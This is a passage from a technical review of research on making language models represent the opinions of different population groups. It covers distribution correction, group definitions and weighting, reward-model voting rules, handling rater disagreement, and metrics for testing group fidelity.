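A developer with survey data can also correct a model's response distributions directly. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, do this without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model predicts shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 for a question about trust in doctors, while the real shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.15. Each pair of predicted and real shares, such as 0.6 and 0.25, is one training example for a regression that estimates real shares from predicted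 ones. The estimates are then rescaled to sum to one.

Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys. They scored predictions as one minus the normalised earth mover's distance, in percent. The correction raised the score in 94.8 percent of the settings, and the average gain was 16.3 points. One to ten example distributions were often enough. A correction learned from two of the surveys also improved predictions for the third in at least 85 percent of settings.

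The correction did not help every group. When models stated percentages without demographic details, it raised the average score for Central Africa from 69.7 to 81.1 but lowered it for Northern Europe from 86.2 to 84.1. Adding demographic details made little difference after correction, raising the score for stated percentages from 85.1 to 86.2, averaged over the five main models.

The method can learn little about any particular group because the regression's only input is the predicted share. In the example, it gives the same output for both answers with a predicted share of 0.2, although their real shares are 0.5 and 0.1. Some of the gains may not depend on the language model. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 main combinations of model and method without demographic details ended with the same score, 80.3, after starting between 46.5 and 75.3. Most likely, the regression gave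 every answer an equal share regardless of the model's predictions.

Jo does train the model's weights, with a loss equivalent to the one used for SubPOP. Jo trained models on one of eight topics at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested them on the others. Predictions improved for all but one combination of topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

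After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most subjects of a general-knowledge exam, perhaps because both tasks use lettered answers. Its free-text replies showed no obvious change. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to prompts such as "name something people read". That copy's exam results improved, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and regularly told jokes without a punchline. With only one billion weights, this model may be more fragile than a larger one.

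Jo's model predicts the opinions of the American public as a whole and receives no information about groups. It shows that shared weights can learn divided opinions, but not that they can distinguish one group's opinions from another's. The SubPOP results are better evidence for the second claim.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To test whether separate adapters help, researchers would need to train CuMA and a shared-weight model on the same profiles and survey answers, with the same loss. The two should also train a similar number of weights. To match the 4.15 percent of weights that CuMA trains, a single LoRA adapter would need a rank of about 700 instead of 64. Researchers should choose each method's learning rate separately on held-out data and train each method several times. They should also apply the same temperature adjustment to both, since part of any gain could come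 from better-calibrated confidence.

The scores should come from groups with enough respondents to give a reliable distribution. They should be compared with those of a resample of real respondents, equal probabilities for every answer, and a corrected prediction that ignores the group. Leaving out whole countries would test transfer to unfamiliar populations. Another control would give CuMA's router a random person's profile while keeping the correct one in the prompt. If the predictions stayed just as accurate, the benefit would come from having more adapters rather than from matching them to people.

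Even if shared weights did equally well, separate components could be easier to maintain. Jang and colleagues could add a preference without changing the existing models. CuMA lacks this advantage because its router and adapters are trained together, so a developer who added an adapter for a neglected group would also have to retrain the router.

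## Which groups should count, and for how much?

Before adding a component for a neglected group, a developer has to decide what the groups are. The developer can define them by demographic labels, community membership, stated values, or patterns in people's answers, and then has to give each group a weight. Data can show which grouping best predicts people's answers, but they determine the weights only when the goal is to describe a population.

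### What predicts a person's answers

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several descriptions of a person by how much each one helps a language model predict that person's ratings. They trained a nine-billion-weight model with no information about the person, then trained further copies with demographic details, with some of the person's earlier ratings, or with a value profile. A value profile is a short text in which another language model describes the values that seem to lie behind those earlier ratings. The usable information in a description d is the amount by which it reduces the prediction loss for people left out of training:

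I = average of −ln P(y | x) − average of −ln P(y | x, d)

Here x is the item and y is the person's rating. If a model gives every actual rating a probability of 0.5 without the description and 0.6 with it, the usable information is 0.69 − 0.51 = 0.18.

On four large datasets, earlier ratings carried the most information, and the best value profiles kept more than 70 percent of it. Demographic details usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where they were more informative than value profiles because they included political affiliation, a strong predictor of answers in a political survey. One of the four datasets provides little evidence about people because its "raters" are abstract values, rights and duties.

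Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to form groups. Starting from 100 profiles, an algorithm searches for a small set that gives the best predictions when each person is matched to the best-fitting profile. These clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic trait, with no more groups than that trait had. On OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched ideology, with one consisting almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. On a dataset about toxic chatbot replies, two clusters kept 60 percent of the usable information and differed mainly in their members' sensitivity to offensive language. When the algorithm formed four clusters, they cut across every demographic category.

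The comparison favours clusters because the system needs some of a person's own ratings to place them in a cluster, but only a form to place them in a demographic group. Some of the profiles also describe narrow tastes, such as tolerance of profanity, more than general values. A developer can use a census to find out how many people are over 65, but not how many belong to a cluster.

A questionnaire measures values without using ratings from the task itself. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used 959 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire based on a 19-value version of Schwartz's theory. They picked 152 very different people from this sample and had the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 advise each of them on dilemmas in which two values conflict. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The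 table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's own priorities, along with a third model's rating of the reply's logic on a five-point scale.

| What the system had about the user | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Only the priorities relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 | 3.8 |
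| The relevant priorities, plus adapters trained on those values | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, but the value prompts name the values being scored and the demographic prompt doesn't. Choosing the most varied profiles probably also favoured people who are unusual for their demographic group. The study measures the values that replies express, so it can't show how well stated values predict people's answers. Human readers noticed a smaller effect than the correlations might suggest. On a six-point scale, they rated the targeted values at 4.62 in replies written with the relevant priorities and 4.44 in those written without them.

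Evidence on communities is mixed. Lin and Wei's model, trained on Reddit communities, predicted individuals' survey answers better than demographic prompts did, but Goyal and colleagues gained only about one point by training a separate model for each community. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a community as an ordinary demographic group, because its shared views may reflect its norms or the kind of people who join. None of these researchers compared all four kinds of grouping on the same people and questions, so there is no overall ranking.

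Fairness, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to prefer one grouping to another. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they never chose. A person can also read a written profile of their values and correct it. The researchers still see a need for demographic data, because without it a developer can't check whether a system works worse for some groups.

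### Finer groups, fewer respondents

National labels hide a lot of disagreement within countries, and combining several attributes seems an obvious remedy. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) describes each World Values Survey respondent by 11 attributes, including country, age, religion, income and occupation. The paper found that religion, income or occupation predicted some values better than country did.

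DVMap keeps a combination of profile and question only if everyone with that profile gave the same answer. Zhu and colleagues call the result "high-consensus" data, but only about a third of the samples match another on all 11 attributes, so in most cases the consensus is one person's answer.

Training on these data raised the accuracy of a model with four billion weights from 44.3 to 47.9 percent on profiles it hadn't seen. Keeping the profiles whose members disagreed and using the majority's answer for them gave 46.5 percent. The test profiles also came from the filtered data, so the scores don't measure how the model handles groups that disagree. A version with eight billion weights reached 48.6 percent, about the same as GPT-4o without this training (48.5 percent).

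Estimates for small groups are less precise because the standard error of a survey share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n). When opinion is evenly split, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 respondents, 2.9 with 300 and 9.1 with 30. If a country is split 50 to 50 and the true figure for one subgroup is 55 percent, using the national figure for the subgroup gives an error of five points. An estimate from 30 of its members will typically be off by more than that, so the finer grouping makes the prediction worse.

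Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which combines the two figures:

estimate = λ · (subgroup's share) + (1 − λ) · (broader group's share)

A common choice is λ = τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the subgroup's standard error and τ is the typical difference between subgroups and the broader group. If τ is nine points, λ is about 0.5 with 30 respondents and 0.9 with 300. If 70 percent of the 30 respondents and 50 percent of the broader group say yes, the estimate for the subgroup is about 60 percent. This reduces error on average, but it makes a small group with truly distinctive views look more typical than it is. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend reporting the size of every group and testing the model on questions where groups barely differ, because a model that produces clear group differences on those questions is stereotyping.

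### Can a model learn combinations it hasn't seen?

If a model could predict the views of older Malay Singaporeans from data on older people and data on Malays, developers wouldn't need a large sample of every combination. Tan, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), using data from 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models on 50 groups, defined by one attribute or by sex combined with age, religion or ethnicity. They then tested the models on 48 other groups that combined age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion. The task was to name a group's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

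Average accuracy rose 17.4 points, from 45.0 to 62.4 percent, with gains for individual models ranging from 2.9 to 36.4 points. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4 percent without this training. In free-text replies, the trained models' overall win rate against GPT-4.1 rose by only about one point.

The test groups were new combinations of traits, but their members' answers to the same questions had already been used in training. A 60-year-old Malay woman in a test group, for example, had contributed to the training answers for Malays, for women and for people aged 55 to 64. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could improve by learning what Singaporeans in general say. The main comparison has no baseline that always gives the national answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects knowledge of particular groups.

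Before training, the models were better at answering for young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than for older people, Malays and Indians. Training helped every group in the two sets of combinations below, but some remained well behind the others.

| Group | Accuracy before, percent | Accuracy after, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, aged 25 to 34 | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Malay, aged 25 to 34 | 41.2 | 61.9 |
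| Malay, aged 55 to 64 | 39.7 | 55.2 |
| Indian Hindu | 44.3 | 66.9 |
| Malay Muslim | 44.0 | 62.5 |

Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups but widened the gap in how far wrong answers were from the right one. The second result depends on using relative gaps. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the scale, and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The absolute gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26 to 33 percent of the largest error.

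The minimum of 30 respondents per group also excluded some people. Six age bands and three ethnicities make 18 combinations, of which 13 were large enough. The five that were too small are all Malay or Indian, including the 65-and-over group for each of those ethnicities. The target also hides minority views within a group, because a group that splits 51 to 49 has the same target as a unanimous one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend training on full response distributions.

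### Three weighting rules, three different choices

Suppose a city asks an AI system what to build on an empty plot. Young adults are 60 percent of residents, parents 30 percent and older people 10 percent. The table shows how satisfied each group would be, from 0 to 10, and three ways of combining the scores.

| Option | Young adults | Parents | Older people | Weighted by population | Equal weights | Lowest score |
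|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports pitch | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Playground | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Garden | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5 |

Weighting groups by population favours the sports pitch, weighting them equally favours the playground, and maximising the lowest group score, as MaxMin-RLHF does, favours the garden. All three calculations assume that a score of 5 means the same thing to every group.

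Two of the rules also depend on how the designer draws the groups. Under equal weights, three views each get a third of the weight. If the designer splits one view into two components that give the same answers, that view gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.9 under the view that is split and 0.2 under each of the others. The split raises the weighted average from 0.43 to 0.55, so the majority answer changes from no to yes even though nobody's views have changed.

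Modular Pluralism by default gives equal weight to two left-leaning, two centrist and two right-leaning models, so adding a third left-leaning model would raise that side's share of the weight from 33 to 43 percent. Equal weights did almost as well as the best of the five weightings that Yehudai and colleagues tested, but a psychological theory had fixed their ten components in advance. Without such a theory, a designer can change the result by deciding how many components to build.

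Protecting the worst-served group has a similar weakness. Suppose one in ten of the older residents has severe hay fever and would score the garden 0 and the playground 5. If the designer counts them as a separate group, the garden's lowest score falls to 0 and the playground wins. Someone always has to decide how small a group can be and still determine the outcome.

Population shares avoid the splitting problem. If 20 percent of people hold a view and the designer divides them into two groups of 10 percent, their total weight is still 20 percent. But the groups must not overlap, as the mixture formula requires. Imagine a town of 100 people with 50 women and 40 trade union members, 20 of whom are women. Thirty of the women and 28 of the union members support a proposal, as do 6 of the 30 men outside the union. With each supporter counted once, the total is

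30 + 28 − (union women in favour) + 6

The group figures aren't enough to work out the number to subtract. It could be anything from 8 to 20, which puts total support between 44 and 56 percent, so the town may or may not have a majority in favour. The designer can solve this by using four separate groups (women in the union, women outside it, men in the union and men outside it), but each group then has fewer respondents.

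### Matching disagreement without naming groups

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid choosing groups altogether. They learn several reward functions, each with a weight, from the shares of people who prefer one reply to another. If 70 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, then functions with 70 percent of the total weight should score A higher. For a prompt x and replies y₁ and y₂, the predicted share is

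p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)]

where r_j is a reward function, α_j is its weight, and the bracket counts as 1 if the function prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. A set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this prediction and the real share is at most ε. Splitting one function into two identical copies doesn't give its view more influence, because the copies have to share its weight.

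A few functions can represent a large population for the same reason that a small poll can. If we could pick k people at random and use their preferences as the functions, the expected squared error on any comparison would be p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε always exists, but also that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in every case, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

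Their practical method therefore adds one reward model at a time. The first learns to predict the shares of votes, each later one learns from the remaining errors, and the algorithm readjusts the weights after every addition. They tested it on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each comparison, although in one of them the annotators were models. On prompts left out of training, two to four reward models were often enough to beat any possible single function that only picks a winner. Such a function is at least 30 points off when people split 70 to 30. A single reward model that outputs probabilities doesn't have this limit, so the benchmark is easy to beat. But with several functions, a developer can train a separate language model on each and get different replies, which a single well-calibrated probability doesn't allow.

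The functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair of replies, so their comparison data are identical. But nobody in the first population likes B best, while half of the second does. A perfectly calibrated system could therefore produce a reply that is no one's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to rule this out, and they suggest asking people to rank larger sets of replies.

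The method also weights groups implicitly. Every annotator counts equally, so whoever recruits the annotators decides how much each part of society counts. Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can discard functions that disagree with most people unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This could exclude extreme views, but also an ordinary minority whose tastes are consistently different.

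### Letting reward models vote

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes the weighting explicit by having a jury of reward models vote on candidate replies. Each juror represents one person, and its reward function is a weighted sum of a few functions that all jurors share. When values change, the developer asks new people a small number of questions and estimates only their weights, which uses far fewer resources than training new reward models.

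Freedman tested the design on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and purity. Juries of 30 voted on replies about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules:

- Plurality picks the reply with the most first places.
- Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the reply with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the jurors' next choices.
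- Borda count gives each reply points according to its place in every ranking.
- Copeland's method picks the reply that wins the most head-to-head contests.

When all jurors came from the same century, the four rules usually agreed on the most frequent winner. When the jury drew equally from all three centuries, they disagreed on two of the three questions. On both, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda count and Copeland's method most often chose the 20th-century jury's. This is probably because the simulated 16th-century jurors agreed closely, so their first choices mostly went to one reply, whereas Borda count and Copeland's method favour replies that many jurors rank fairly high. Because Freedman wrote the simulated values by hand, the results show that the choice of rule can matter, but not how often it would with real people.

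Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-duplicate reply doesn't change which view wins. Language models often generate several similar replies, which could otherwise split their supporters' votes. The method doesn't protect against duplicate jurors, since a second juror with the same values still adds a vote.

Developers who train one reward model on everyone's comparisons are choosing a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Freedman cites a proof that this standard method implicitly follows Borda count.

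Values may also change while a jury is in use. Freedman proposes keeping only jurors recruited in the last ω periods, and proves that if the population's values move by at most δ per period, old jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error, or 2δ when ω = 5. A shorter window makes the jury more current but smaller, so it represents the population less precisely.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

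In most training data, disagreements between raters are resolved before a reward model is trained, usually by majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured the effect of how disagreements are handled. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts, with about three people rating each reply. Raters gave different answers in 85 percent of cases. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows the average change in the toxicity of the models' replies, as scored by GPT-4o-mini.

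| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. The amount of data could explain part of this, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples, and requiring full agreement removes most of the data. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The benefit therefore seems to come more from letting minority ratings influence the result than from preserving disagreement. For example, if three people rate a reply 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2.

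In this experiment, how raters' disagreements were handled affected toxicity more than which group supplied the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than those trained on men's, but the difference was only 0.035, compared with 0.084 between models trained on all ratings and those trained on the majority vote. Women disagreed with one another about as much as men did, so giving each group its own component would still hide most of the disagreement.

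Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from representing the raters' opinions. A model that learns to avoid anything a minority finds toxic may be safer without reflecting the range of those opinions.

### Describing opinion and deciding what to do

A survey can show how many residents want each option for the empty plot, but not which one the city should build. Wu and Bodhwani note that protecting minorities, matching the population and helping the worst-off group can each justify different weights. They recommend that developers who combine such aims report both the benefit to the groups concerned and any loss of accuracy in representing opinion. Residents could inspect the rule used in Freedman's jury and object to it, but they would need reasons from outside the data to choose another.

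Sometimes a system shouldn't reflect the population's views at all. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer than a calibrated range of replies. They add that an apparently neutral answer can still favour one side through its framing, and that refusing too often makes a system less useful.

In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. An average of everyone's ratings describes how toxic these raters found a reply, but once a developer trains a model on that average, it also determines what the model will say to women, who on average see more harm in the same replies. The developer could give women's ratings more weight because many of the prompts concern the treatment of women. That would make the average a less accurate description of the raters, so the developer would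 have to defend the choice as a judgement about fairness.

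## How can fidelity to a group be tested?

Wu and Bodhwani use an example to show that a model can match a population perfectly overall while misrepresenting both of its groups. Two groups of equal size choose an option at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, but the model predicts the reverse. The actual and predicted overall rates are both 0.5, so comparing only the overall rates shows no error, even though the prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

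The errors cancel at only one set of weights, so even someone who only wants the total can get a wrong answer when the groups' shares change. If the first group grows to 70 percent of the population, the true rate rises to 0.62 and the model's predicted rate falls to 0.38. A system made of components is at greater risk of error because it may also use one group's prediction on its own, for example to answer from that group's perspective.

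An evaluator who tests each group separately has to summarise the results. Suppose a model is off by 2 points for a group of 900 people, by 4 points for a group of 80 and by 30 points for a group of 20. The average error is 2.7 points if every person counts equally and 12 points if every group does, while the worst error is 30 points. Wu and Bodhwani recommend choosing the summary that fits the claim. A pollster might report the average across people, but a developer who promises that no group is badly misrepresented should report the worst error.

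### Does conditioning bring the model closer?

Naming a group in the prompt usually changes a model's answers, so a change alone is weak evidence of fidelity. Wu and Bodhwani give a test for steering that compares two distances:

Δ_g = D(P_0, P_g) − D(P_s, P_g)

P_g is the group's real response distribution, P_0 is the model's distribution when nothing mentions the group, P_s is the model's distribution when conditioned on the group, and D is any distance between distributions. Δ_g is positive when conditioning brings the model closer to the group. In the earlier abortion example, the persona moved the model's figure for Republicans from 60 to 10 percent, while the real figure was 36 percent, so Δ_g is 0.24 − 0.26 = −0.02.

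*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to four models. It used 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of country and language, and reported the size of each change separately from Δ. Qwen3-235B changed many of its answers when asked how someone from Great Britain, Canada or the United States would answer, but Δ was −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. About a quarter of the answers moved closer to the survey results, while about 40 percent moved further away.

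The models did better with countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose people differ from the models' defaults on religion and other prominent issues. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that Britain and the United States are harder because they require smaller, more selective changes. An average Δ depends partly on which countries the evaluator includes, since a poor default leaves more room for improvement.

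Δ can be positive even when a model can't tell groups apart. Suppose two groups say yes at rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and a model's default is 0.9. If naming either group moves the model to 0.55, Δ is 0.35 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, yet the model gives the same answer for both groups.

### Accuracy, adaptability and structure

In September 2026, da Silva and colleagues proposed Population Fidelity, a framework that tests the differences between groups as well as the prediction for each group. Its three measures are all based on the normalised earth mover's distance.

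Accuracy is one minus the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group.

Adaptability compares how much groups differ in the model's answers with how much they differ in the survey. The evaluator calculates the distance between every pair of groups in the survey and takes the median, then does the same for the model's answers. The ratio A is the model's median divided by the survey's. The model understates the differences if A is below one and exaggerates them if A is above one. The score is the smaller of A and 1/A, so halving the differences lowers the score as much as doubling them.

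Structure measures whether the groups that differ more in the survey also differ more in the model's answers. It is the rank correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances, with negative values set to zero. For example, if young and old people are far apart in the survey and men and women are close together, the same should hold in the model's answers.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product). In a simplified version of an example from da Silva and colleagues, three groups of equal size say yes at rates of 40, 50 and 60 percent, and three models each exactly match the overall rate of 50 percent.

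| Answers | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40 | 50 | 60 | | | | |
| Flat model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerating model | 30 | 50 | 70 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Swapping model | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish these models. An ordinary average of the three measures would give the swapping model 0.64, because its high accuracy and adaptability would offset its lack of structure. Da Silva and colleagues chose the geometric mean, which gives it zero, because they regard all three properties as necessary.

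However, the score can be high even when a model reverses the order of the groups. Suppose a fourth model does this, predicting 60, 50 and 40 percent. The distances between the groups are all correct, so adaptability and structure are both 1. Accuracy falls only to 0.87, and the overall score is 0.95, higher than for the exaggerating model. Structure depends on how far apart two groups are, not on which of them is more in favour. To catch the reversal described at the start of this section, an evaluator should also check whether the groups are in the right order.

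### What Population Fidelity found

Da Silva and colleagues applied the framework to the four questions and the demographic groups from Boelaert and colleagues' study of machine bias. They tested six open models with 2 billion to 31 billion weights, both as released and after fine-tuning. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of answers from Mixtral-8x7B. This gave 164 combinations of model version, question and elicitation method.

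Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three measures in 159 combinations, and accuracy never was.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model can score fairly high on this scale without capturing how groups differ. Giving every group the survey's average answer scores between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and this baseline matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which uses the real average, while the models had to estimate it.

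More variation didn't mean better structure. Excluding the fine-tuned versions and Mixtral, 43 of 52 combinations flattened the differences between groups and nine exaggerated them. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. A persona that strongly changes a model's answers may therefore create differences that don't exist in the real groups.

Newer models show signs of progress. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, while archived answers from GPT-3 scored zero. However, Terra scored lower than GPT-3 on political ideology, at 0.27 compared with 0.32.

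The fine-tuning followed CultureLLM, a 2024 method that trains a model on survey questions paired with one target answer per culture. Da Silva and colleagues trained a version of each of the six open models for Germany and another for Mexico. They then compared each version with its original on all four questions using two elicitation methods, which made 48 comparisons per country. The table shows average changes within the target country, except for adaptability, where it shows the median score before and after training.

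| Measure | Germany | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the country's average answer | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Adaptability | 0.754 to 0.496 | 0.616 to 0.421 |
| Structure | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Overall score | −0.021 | −0.010 |

Mexican training moved the models closer to the average Mexican answer, and German training moved them further from the German one. Neither made the models better at reproducing the differences between groups within the country, and both made the groups more alike. A test of the national average alone would have missed this and counted the Mexican training as a success. The method gives the model a single answer for the whole country, and that answer contains no information about how young and old Mexicans differ.

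### Separating flattening from caricature

A similar problem arises between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. For each question, the method averages the countries' response distributions, giving each country equal weight. It then calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and that average, and takes the mean over all countries and questions. The score is the mean for the simulated answers as a percentage of the mean for the real ones. Below 100 percent, the simulated countries differ too little (flattening), and above 100 percent they differ too much (caricature).

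They first checked the measure on real survey data by moving every country a fifth of the way towards the average. The score fell to 62 percent on the World Values Survey questions, but the change introduced only 0.5 percent of the typical error of the language models they tested. Making all the countries identical raised that figure to only 9.3 percent. An ordinary measure of error would therefore barely register the complete loss of national differences.

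The percentages are easy to misread because, for small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. Shrinking the differences to 0.8 of their real size gives a score near 0.8², or 64 percent. A score of 25 percent therefore means the differences are about half their real size, and 400 percent means they are about double. Adaptability doesn't involve this squaring, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

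Chae and colleagues then simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models and three kinds of persona. They used six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a 50-item personality questionnaire in three. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the World Values Survey questions.

| Persona | Average divergence from real answers | Differences between countries |
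|---|---|---|
| Names only the country | 0.247 | 439% |
| Expands a one-line persona into a profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| Combines many attributes from a fixed list | 0.085 | 27% |

The attribute personas have the lowest error, but they lose about half of the real difference between countries. The pattern was similar elsewhere. Attribute personas had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they flattened the differences between countries the most in all eight, with scores from 14 to 59 percent. Personas that named only the country scored from 184 to 501 percent.

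The flattening may come from the personas rather than the models. The method draws attributes such as beliefs and lifestyle from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and Germans start with much the same mix of traits.

Some of the caricature may come from too little disagreement within each simulated country rather than from stereotyping. When all 300 respondents get the same prompt, the model may give nearly the same answer each time. If two countries really split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60 on a question, and the model always gives each country's majority answer, the simulated countries will look completely different.

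Chae and colleagues point out that their measure can't detect two countries swapping places. It also can't separate culture from the survey year, the translation or the makeup of the sample, all of which affect how much the real countries appear to differ.

### Token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

A fidelity score also depends on how the evaluator obtains the model's answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, asking it to write a sequence of 30 answers as if sampling from the group, and asking it to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

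The first test gave the model all the information it needed. The prompt gave the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. The model came much closer when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

The same happened with groups. The table shows the average total variation distance from real answers on two sets of opinion questions and a new set about which books people would read. Lower is better, and giving every answer an equal share would score 0.363.

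| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Depending on the method, an evaluator could conclude that GPT-4 is much worse or much better than equal shares. Part of the gap comes from overconfidence. Adjusting the temperature of GPT-4's token probabilities reduced its distance to 0.273, though the same adjustment barely helped Llama 3. Some of the error in the sequences is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

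These results cast doubt on some early evidence about whose opinions models reflect, because Santurkar and colleagues read token probabilities, a method that Meister and colleagues argue underestimates what models know about groups. But stated percentages are a weak test too. On the two datasets where crowd workers also guessed the groups' answers, GPT-4's distance from their actual answers was 0.204 and the workers' was 0.250, but people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

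*Survey Response Generation* repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with eight methods, ten open models and 32 million simulated answers about politics in the United States and Germany. Stated percentages again matched subgroups well. For votes in the 2017 German election, they reduced the distance by 0.22 compared with token probabilities, but for the 2016 American election the difference was too small to be reliable. Token probabilities were also less stable. The researchers reversed the answer options or labelled them with letters, then measured the larger models' agreement with their own earlier answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.27 with token probabilities, 0.60 with stated percentages and 0.74 when the model had to pick one option.

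Researchers disagree about whether a model should reason before it answers. *Survey Response Generation* found no consistent benefit from reasoning. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that reasoning followed by sampled answers gave the best match to the World Values Survey in six countries, and it recommends at least 100 samples per question. The two studies used different surveys and models, so both results may be right.

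A model's answers can be varied without being accurate. In a test on travel destinations, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 for a single choice 300 times and got only two destinations. One request for a full distribution produced 35. Only data on real travellers could show which result is more accurate.

The best test collects answers from the model in the same way as the finished system will. If a simulation asks for one answer per persona, a test that asks the model what percentage of the group would give each answer may overestimate the simulation's fidelity, because the model can describe a split in opinion that its single answers don't reproduce.

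### The user, a persona or a third person

The wording of the request matters as well. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four versions of each survey question. One used only the local language and named no country. The others added "I am from [country]," "Answer as if you are from [country]," or "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" The table shows the average Δ for each version, measured from the model's default answer in English.

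| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

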